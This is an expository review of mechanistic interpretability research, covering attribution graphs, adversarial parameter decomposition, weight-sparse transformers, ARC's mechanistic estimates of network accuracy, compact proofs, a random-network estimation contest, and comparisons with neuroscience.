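Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another, which is the main thing an explanation should cover. The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the letter B in the model's answer came from option B, but not how the model identified option B as correct. We couldn't use the graph to predict that the model would choose a different letter if the question were about American independence.

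*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of this. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying information from one by information from the other. If we write the vector at each position as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, so researchers can see which pairs contribute most.

They used this to study how Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and others when it didn't, whereas the researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The earlier graphs could not have predicted this, because they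 held the attention patterns constant.

The method's explanations are still incomplete. A head converts its scores into proportions, so explaining why it attended to one position may require explaining why the other positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues have to look for such effects by hand. In the multiple-choice example, they found that heads attend to features marking the correct answer, but error terms hid how the model determined which answer was correct.

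Other researchers replace the attention layers too. He, Wang and colleagues developed a sparse substitute for them in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2026), and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that combine this substitute with transcoders. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model itself through extra training, after which 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90% of the attention effects in GPT-2's graphs. Some work still uses fixed attention, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

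### Splitting the model's own weights

A transcoder has a different structure from the MLPs it replaces, so it may compute the same outputs differently. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which splits the original weights into pieces that add up to those weights.

A layer's weights form matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. VPD writes each matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

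W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent measures how much of one pattern, V, is in the input vector and writes a proportional amount of another pattern, U. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the subcomponents don't capture. For example, suppose a matrix turns (x, y) into (x + y, 2y). We can split it into one subcomponent that reads x and writes (x, 0), and another that reads y and writes (y, 2y). On the input (3, 0), the second contributes nothing, so removing it doesn't change the output.

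In a real model, it is harder to tell which subcomponents matter. VPD trains a second neural network to give each one an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. If g is 0, removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. To test this, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 0.2 can therefore have any mask from 0.2 to 1.

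The output should stay the same for every combination of masks, which is a much stricter requirement than staying the same when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the logit by 5, so VPD should mark both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which every text in the training data has its own component, built to produce the right output for that text alone. Using one component at a time would reproduce the model perfectly but explain nothing. The stricter test rules this out, because components meant for other texts would interfere when partly switched on.

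Nobody can check every combination of masks, so training uses some random masks and some that an adversary, a search program, adjusts step by step to do as much damage as possible. The training objective is a weighted sum of five penalties:

| Penalty | What increases it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial error | The output changes under the adversary's masks |
| Random error | The output changes under random masks |
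| Importance | Many subcomponents count as important at the same position |
| Frequency | The same subcomponent is important at many positions |
| Remainder | The subcomponents leave out part of the original weights |

The frequency penalty grows slightly faster than frequency. One subcomponent that matters half of the time therefore adds more to the penalty than two that each matter a quarter of the time, which makes VPD less likely to combine unrelated functions in one subcomponent.

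### How much of the model VPD recovers

The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then applied VPD to all its attention and MLP matrices. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use after training, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each position. When they allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoder features kept splitting into narrower ones. Many attention subcomponents spanned several heads, which would be hard to discover by studying one head at a time.

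The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks and without the remainder. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. Compute recovered is the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Keep all subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
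| Keep those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Keep those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Multiply each by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above zero, about 2% of those in use, raises the loss by 0.23, to the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Random masks do better, presumably because they leave the "unimportant" subcomponents partly on. Those subcomponents seem to contribute something together, even if few of them matter individually.

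### What the adversary found

Bushnaq and colleagues then gave a new adversary more steps to find damaging masks. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's probabilities for the next token don't change.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 20 steps, the model had changed noticeably, but the text it generated still made some sense. After 160 steps, the masked model predicted much worse than it would have by giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a divergence of at most about 10.8.

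The adversary could only reduce subcomponents to the extent that VPD had marked them as unimportant. Its success means that some combinations of these subcomponents matter a great deal, so the importance values can't be used to predict the effect of every ablation. The adversary's success also casts doubt on the plan of explaining a model one text at a time and then combining the explanations. The plan works only if the subcomponents needed for one text don't disrupt the model on another, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

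They also argue that a good decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every possible adversary. A network can contain many circuits that are inactive on a given text but still add a little noise. Suppose 500 of them add 0.01 to some value and another 500 subtract 0.01, so the total is zero. An adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the total to 5, even though none of the circuits was doing anything useful. To make this harder, they require the adversary to use the same masks on a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic flaws instead of noise in one text.

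They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations people will realistically want to make, and on which texts, and requiring robustness for those. This is sensible for someone who wants to edit a model, but it makes the decomposition's accuracy depend on a list of planned uses. An ablation that nobody planned could still have effects that the decomposition doesn't predict.

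### Six subcomponents or 150

The adversary also changes what an explanation of a single prediction looks like. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents responsible, first without an adversary and then with one. The first search found six subcomponents and the second found 150. The table shows the probability of "her" when the researchers tested each set:

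| Masks | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each by its importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents have a simple interpretation. Some carry the information that the princess is female to the next position, and the others detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. They still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess", but too confidently, because they leave out the parts of the model that favour other words. Someone who relied on them would expect the model to give "her" a probability higher than 59%. The larger set has the same fault without an adversary, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all of it.

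They think many published circuits have this problem, since researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything else at once. That seems likely, because when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets of heads to remove from their circuit for choosing between names, they also found large failures that ordinary tests had missed.

VPD did support one successful prediction about changing the weights. The researchers found a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and changed what it writes so that the model would produce the surprised face ":o" instead. This worked, with some side effects on other text, though the researchers say they picked a favourable case. Standard fine-tuning with 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

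For now, VPD can't predict the model's behaviour on a new text without running the model. The network that assigns importance needs the original model's activations as input, and its published dimensions imply more than 400 million weights, many times more than the original model has. The graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody can calculate an output from them. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a full explanation should be an algorithm that could run in place of the network, and that they have not yet produced one.

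### Models trained to be easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they mean-ablated everything else. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

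The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing one. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections in total, including the 9 it uses, so the researchers hope they could have found it without knowing the task in advance.

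The researchers could also predict how a model would fail. In one task, the model decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. In a simplified version, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 20 tokens, two brackets also give 0.1. They therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it use too many.

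Both predictions were correct for the whole model, not just the isolated circuit. The failure on long lists also closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. This account is more detailed than a prediction that a repeated name will cause more errors, because the circuit shows what makes the failure worse and by how much. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so the finding was not limited to sparse models.

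Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, and making a model of a given size sparser makes its predictions worse. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones were more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models.

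They also explained only three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about a day. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts they left out of their description have another 1,217. Their tests used mean ablation without an adversary like the one in VPD, so the circuits may be less complete than they appear.

To apply sparse models to existing dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are only two examples, but they suggest the models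 represent some of the same information in related ways.

The individual weights of dense models remain much harder to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this was not true of dense models, including the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

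## Very small networks and numerical estimates of their accuracy

Gao and colleagues could predict which lists would cause their sparse model to make mistakes. A harder test is to calculate how often a network makes mistakes from its weights, without running it on any examples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether AI systems are safe, proposes that explaining a trained network means being able to do this. ARC calls the calculated rate a mechanistic estimate.

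ARC is starting with networks far smaller than any language model. In January 2026, it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should first find it easy to understand networks with a few hundred parameters.

### Deduction against sampling

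The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count the correct answers. This relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble the tested ones, which a mechanistic estimate is not allowed to make.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how sampling and mechanistic estimation differ. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, a little over a million, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time, so sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no more information about the network's structure has to give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the analysis gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. If the network does always output 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why in order to estimate the average correctly.

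There is no formal definition of "mechanistic". One of ARC's researchers describes the working rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour, for the whole network or any part of it. Under this rule, we can't conclude that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated on 100 samples. Much of the evidence for the language model circuits described earlier generalises from samples in this way.

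A mechanistic estimate can be poor. For example, if a network chooses one of ten positions, we could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore judges estimates by their squared error for a given amount of computation, and compares them with sampling. If V is the variance of a single result, the average of N random samples has an expected squared error of V/N. An estimator that uses as much computation as N runs of the network has to do at least as well.

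ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always match the accuracy of sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator, and every particular network has an explanation not much longer than its list of weights. Given that explanation, the estimator is as accurate as sampling at any compute budget.

The reasoning is that a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits of input and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple analysis predicts 50%. The gap might exist because only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation that identifies those 10 bits lets the estimator check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. If it can check only 512, it does slightly better than sampling.

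The advantage over sampling is bigger when the outcome has more structure. If a bad outcome requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling it directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate the probability of each with about a million samples, and might need fewer if they understood what caused the events.

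### Counting surprise in bits

An accurate estimate might still come from checking thousands of cases one at a time, which would not amount to much of an explanation. ARC's second test, surprise accounting, penalises this. A result with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The total for an explanation has two parts:

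total surprise = surprise of the checks made in the explanation + surprise of the actual accuracy, given the explanation

ARC compares this total with the amount of optimisation that selected the network, also in bits. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes 10 bits of optimisation. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the optimisation.

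Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and someone explains this by checking every answer. Each check could have gone either way, so the explanation takes 1,000 bits. If training used only 50 bits of optimisation, there must be a shorter explanation for the network's success.

The weakness of this test is that nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation the training used. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit, but often a loose one.

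### A network with 10 parameters

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail reads two numbers, x and then y, and has to pick the position of the second-largest, which is just the smaller one. It has two hidden units, u and v. After a rescaling that doesn't change the network's answers, we can write it as

u₁ = max(0, x)

v₁ = max(0, −x)

u₂ = max(0, y − p u₁ + q v₁)

v₂ = max(0, −y + r u₁ − s v₁)

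D = B v₂ − A u₂

D is the second position's logit minus the first's, so the network picks y when D is positive. Picking y is correct when x is larger than y. A and B are each a positive sum of two output weights. In the trained network, p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1.

If all four of these weights were exactly 1 and A and B were both 2, D would equal 2(x − y), and the network would always be right. With x = 3 and y = 1, for example, u₂ is 0 and v₂ is 2, so D is 4 and the network correctly picks y.

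The trained weights are less tidy, but because every operation is either a sum or a cut-off at zero, D is a simple linear formula within each of six regions:

| x | y | D |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below px | B(rx − y) |
| Positive | Between px and rx | (Ap + Br)x − (A + B)y |
| Positive | Above rx | A(px − y) |
| Negative | Below qx | B(sx − y) |
| Negative | Between qx and sx | (Aq + Bs)x − (A + B)y |
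| Negative | Above sx | A(qx − y) |

In four of the regions, D always has the right sign. In the first, for example, y is less than px, which is at most x, so x is the larger number and D should be positive. It is positive, because rx is at least x.

The line x = y runs through the other two regions, and the network can make mistakes only there. It would make none if the numbers multiplying x and y were equal. In the trained network they agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The boundary where the network changes its answer is therefore slightly tilted from the line x = y, by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. ARC draws x and y from a standard Gaussian distribution, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The predicted error rate is the share of a full circle between the two lines:

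2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This estimate is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. It took only a handful of operations, while ARC calculates that sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The calculation also shows that the inputs the network gets wrong all lie in two thin wedges where x and y are almost equal.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Check | Bits |
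|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which number is larger, the one multiplying x or y, in four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of those numbers in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Each near-equality counts for 11 bits because it holds to 1 part in 2¹¹. The third line seems to follow from the second by the formulas above, so 36 bits may be a fairer total. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation in training, since training probably had to make those numbers nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood, though it has not measured the optimisation independently.

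### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

Checking every region works for the 10-parameter network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a much deeper network, the checks would total more bits of surprise than the weights contain and take far longer than sampling.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis, so that one check could stand for several. It produced two estimates of the accuracy that use different amounts of computation, and found that it could roughly match sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network fully, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis was at least good enough for ARC to build an improved version of the network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

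ARC has not managed to do the same for a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. It has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out what five of them do. Four of these follow simple rules, if we round their weights to 0, 1 or −1. When the network reads a number x, the new values are

neuron 2 = old neuron 2 + old neuron 4

neuron 4 = max(0, x − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4)

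neuron 6 = max(0, old neuron 2 − x)

neuron 7 = max(0, old neuron 2 + old neuron 4 − x)

All four start at 0. If the first three numbers are 2, 5 and 3, they change like this:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far (or 0, if every number has been negative). Neuron 7 gives the largest number so far minus the latest one, which at the end is 5 − 3 = 2. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number before the latest, here the 5, so the largest number is 3 and the result is 3 − 3 = 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that.

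These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that calculates all ten of them, and it was 99% accurate.

The handmade version shows how a network could do the task, but the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the handmade version. Apart from the five neurons already described, most have dense connections to the rest. The rounding also introduces errors that grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons. ARC therefore has no good way to derive the 95.3% figure from the five neurons. Sampling 10,000 random lists would estimate it to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

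ARC invited others to try, and at least two readers made progress. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the signals they receive from the previous step are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula had an R² of 0.992, though only about 0.95 on some subsets of the data. The reader only partly understood how the network's weights produce this behaviour, and had not examined most of the other neurons or how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

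The other reader, Keane, looked at the whole network. Ablating almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy. When Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. The network also seems to encode its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Keane then found that the set of active neurons is quite stable once a large number has arrived. If we know which neurons are active, the remaining steps combine into a single linear calculation.

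That could eventually lead to an estimate, but Keane found the patterns by running the network. A mechanistic estimate would have to deduce them from the weights and then calculate how often each one leads to a mistake. Nobody appears to have published a full solution since.

### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues had already tried to measure how well a network is understood by using proofs about its accuracy. Their paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), studied small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. They looked for proofs of lower bounds on the models' accuracy, and judged each proof by its length, meaning the computation needed to check it, and by how close its bound was to the true accuracy.

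The simplest proof runs the model on every input. Its bound is exact, but with four numbers that can each take 64 values, it needs 64⁴ runs, or almost 17 million. A proof can be much shorter if it uses the model's mechanism. If we know that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, we can check the attention and the copying separately instead of checking every combination. If we are wrong about the mechanism or have only part of it, the short proof still holds but its bound will be loose, so a short proof of a tight bound is evidence that we understand the model.

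Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was "structureless errors", the small leftover parts of a model's weights that fit no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it also proves that these errors behave randomly. If 100 leftover terms could each shift a result by 0.01 in either direction, the worst case is a total shift of 1, but the typical shift is only about 0.1 if their directions are effectively random. The proof's bound therefore becomes loose as the errors build up from layer to layer.

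A mechanistic estimate can make this assumption because it is a best guess without a guarantee and has to be accurate only on average. ARC's researchers therefore need a good method for the part of a network that has no pattern, and they have made the most progress on networks that have no pattern at all.

### Wide random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate the average output of networks with random, untrained weights. The networks are plain stacks of layers, like the MLPs inside a transformer, and their inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

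The method passes a description of the whole distribution of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron receives z = 0.6x + 0.8y, where x and y are independent Gaussian inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the neuron outputs max(0, z), we can use a formula to calculate that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without trying any values of x and y.

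After the first layer, the signals are no longer exactly Gaussian. The method tracks this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the signals are from Gaussian. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, which keeps the signals close to Gaussian, so the first few orders are enough.

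Wu and colleagues proved that for a network of width n, the best version of the method can reach the same error as sampling with less computation, by a factor proportional to n. The proof has several conditions:

- The number of layers is fixed while the width grows.
- The weights are independent and Gaussian, and the error is an average over many such networks.
- Each neuron's response is a polynomial. (The experiments used max(0, z), which isn't one, and got similar results.)
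- The target error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, is at most a constant times 1/n.

They then tested networks 256 neurons wide. For the same amount of computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the method was less accurate than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons measure computation by counting arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on steps that make up a small part of that count.

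The method did particularly well on rare events. Sampling with 5,695 runs is worse than guessing zero for any event with a probability below 1 in 5,695. Using similar computation, the method estimated probabilities 100 times lower than this threshold with a relative error under 30%.

Training remains the main unsolved problem. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method performed slightly worse than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. They suggest this is because their guarantees apply only to random networks, while training gives the weights structure. They think a future method might separate the weights into structured and random parts. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that they did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

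It is also unknown whether mechanistic methods can match sampling in very deep random networks, or in narrow ones when the required precision is very high.

### A contest on deeper networks

When ARC announced a public contest to improve these methods, it acknowledged that they break down as depth grows. Contestants could use any method to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed computing budget.

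The networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, cites a test in which adding third-order cumulants reduced the error 46-fold at 4 layers but only 1.3-fold at 32.

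The organisers then made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to give deduction a better chance, and this seems to have worked. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo reported beating sampling about 200-fold on a score that combines error and computation. The method builds on Wu and colleagues' method, but it isn't purely deductive because it includes some constants fitted to eight example networks.

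In *predicting a network without running*, another contestant, jamesrahenry, measured the depth at which sampling overtakes deduction. It was about 24 layers for networks 64 wide and beyond 48 layers for networks 1,024 wide, so deduction does have a depth limit, but the limit increases with width.

The contest also produced an example of accuracy without explanation. Two teams found that multiplying the answers from a standard formula by about 0.992 cut the squared error to roughly a third. They found the number by trial, and nobody has been able to derive it. By ARC's standard, there must be a reason this correction works that the formula leaves out.

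### Is average accuracy too narrow a target?

Two networks can both be 95.3% accurate and make completely different mistakes. An account that gives only their accuracy would not distinguish them or predict what either network does with a particular input. If that number were the only test, simply stating it could count as an explanation.

ARC ran into this second problem when it first tried to state the matching sampling principle. Its answer is to split the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The explanation must be fixed before c is chosen at random, and the estimator then has to give the average output over x for that c. If c is 20 bits long, there are more than a million different averages. A short explanation cannot list them all, so it has to describe structure they share.

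This makes the target much broader. In principle, c could specify a perturbation, such as which neuron to hold at zero, and the estimator would then have to predict the effects of ablations. But its error only has to be small on average over contexts, so it could be badly wrong about a few of them. ARC also excludes questions chosen to make the estimator fail. Bushnaq and colleagues, by contrast, used an adversary that chose ablations to make their decomposition fail.

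ARC also replies that accuracy is just a convenient place to start. The same methods could estimate other quantities, including the probability that a model does something catastrophic. ARC studies rare events mainly for this reason, since a model might behave dangerously too rarely for anyone to see it in testing. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, hopes that full explanations would also show when a model will become less accurate on new kinds of input. The reply is convincing about what the approach could do, but so far ARC reports clearly beating sampling on only one trained network, the one with 10 parameters. Its estimates also rely on inputs with a known mathematical distribution, and no such distribution is known for the text that people give to language models.

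A summary of the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, which the field lacks. The definition would be unusual because it does not require anyone to understand the explanation. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and says they could be as long and incomprehensible as the networks themselves.

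Such an explanation would still differ from a copy of the network, because we can learn a copy's average behaviour only by running it many times. An explanation that passes ARC's tests would let us calculate how often a model will fail, even if no person could follow the reasons.

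## Which lessons from biology carry over to transformers

ARC has every parameter of its 432-parameter network and still can't explain the network's accuracy, so more measurements wouldn't help. Neuroscientists who study the worm have the opposite problem, because they lack the strengths of its connections and many of the signs. This table compares what researchers know about each system, assuming they have the transformer's weights:

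| | Sea urchin gene network | Worm nervous system | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Most, for about 50 genes | Nearly all, including gap junctions | All |
| Signs | Clear from perturbations | Uncertain for many synapses | Exact |
| Strengths | Unknown, but the on/off model doesn't need them | Modellers guess them or fit them to recordings | Exact |
| Update rule | On/off logic and a delay of about 3 hours | Modellers assume one or fit it | Exact |
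| Hidden channels | Possibly microRNAs, and forces between cells | Neuropeptides and other diffusing molecules | None |
| Noise | Small enough for on/off rules to ignore | Responses vary from trial to trial | Rounding, and any deliberate randomness in choosing tokens |
| Internal state | On or off for each gene, every three hours | Recordings cover about half the neurons at once | Every activation |
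| Freedom to intervene | A few genes at a time, in a new embryo each time | A few neurons at a time | Any number, in any combination, on exact copies |

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists similar advantages. Researchers can record every artificial neuron's response to millions of inputs and return to the same neurons later. They can all study the same model, whereas no two animals have the same brain. He argues that the weights, together with the rule for each neuron, are in principle enough to reason through the whole network, though ARC's difficulties show that this is far from easy in practice.

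The main problem in modelling the worm is missing measurements, and this problem doesn't arise for transformers. The lessons that might carry over are those that would still apply if neuroscientists had measured everything in the worm.

One lesson is that direct connections can be a poor guide to what a network does, even when we know their exact weights. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, trained small recurrent networks, in which units keep acting on one another over several time steps. For each task, they had worked out how much every input should affect every output. The weights between internal units correlated with this ideal pattern at only 0.03 to 0.24, depending on the task. The researchers then multiplied the weights along each path from an input to an output and added up the paths, counting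 longer paths less. These totals correlated with the ideal pattern at 0.92 to 0.99. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because internal units can end up in any order, which would hide a pattern in the direct weights but not in the totals. Still, the researchers calculated the totals from the weights alone, so the weights did contain the information once they were combined along paths.

### Attention changes the wiring for each text

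A transformer's paths are harder to add up because attention strengthens or weakens them depending on the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates two things that an attention head does. The head chooses which positions to take information from based on the text, and it applies the same transformation to the information it copies, whatever the text.

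Suppose a head's weights give any name a score of 2 and any other word a score of 0, and only two positions are available. If the name comes first, the scores are (2, 0), and the proportions are

e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 and e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.12

If the name comes second, the scores are (0, 2) and the proportions are 0.12 and 0.88. The first position's share of the head's output has fallen by a factor of more than seven, even though no parameter has changed.

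A diagram of which positions influence which therefore describes only one text, and for a text of 1,000 tokens it would need about 500,000 arrows for each head. The worm's effective wiring also seems to depend on circumstances. For example, brief heating broke the link between certain neurons and feeding. Nobody can calculate such a change from the connectome, but anyone can calculate the equivalent change in a transformer by running the model. Predicting it without running the model requires an account of how the attention scores arise, which attribution graphs with fixed attention leave out.

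Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested which tasks need wiring that depends on the input. They trained ordinary transformers and two simplified kinds. In one kind, the weights that compute the attention scores kept their random starting values, but the scores still varied with the text because the vectors entering the heads did. In the other, a random table that was the same for every text determined how much each position contributed to every other.

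| Task | Ordinary attention | Random scoring weights | Same mixing for every text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list of pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Follow a chain of look-ups | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Classify reviews as positive or negative | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Prediction loss on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

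A transformer seems to need wiring that changes with the text to find something in that text, but the weights that determine this wiring hardly need training. The networks in the table could add without such wiring, presumably because the digits are always in the same places. They had the simplified attention throughout training, so the table shows what a transformer can learn without ordinary attention. An ordinary transformer may still use attention to add.

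### Generated text feeds back into the model

Most circuits and attribution graphs describe one pass through the layers. When a model writes, it makes one pass per token and adds each token to its own input. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats the layers, the steps of training and the generated tokens as three separate kinds of time, each with its own dynamics. An account of the layers could be nearly perfect and still fail to predict a long piece of writing. If it predicted the next token correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of the next 500 tokens right less than 1% of the time. (Some of the mistakes would be harmless, since different wording can lead to the same answer.)

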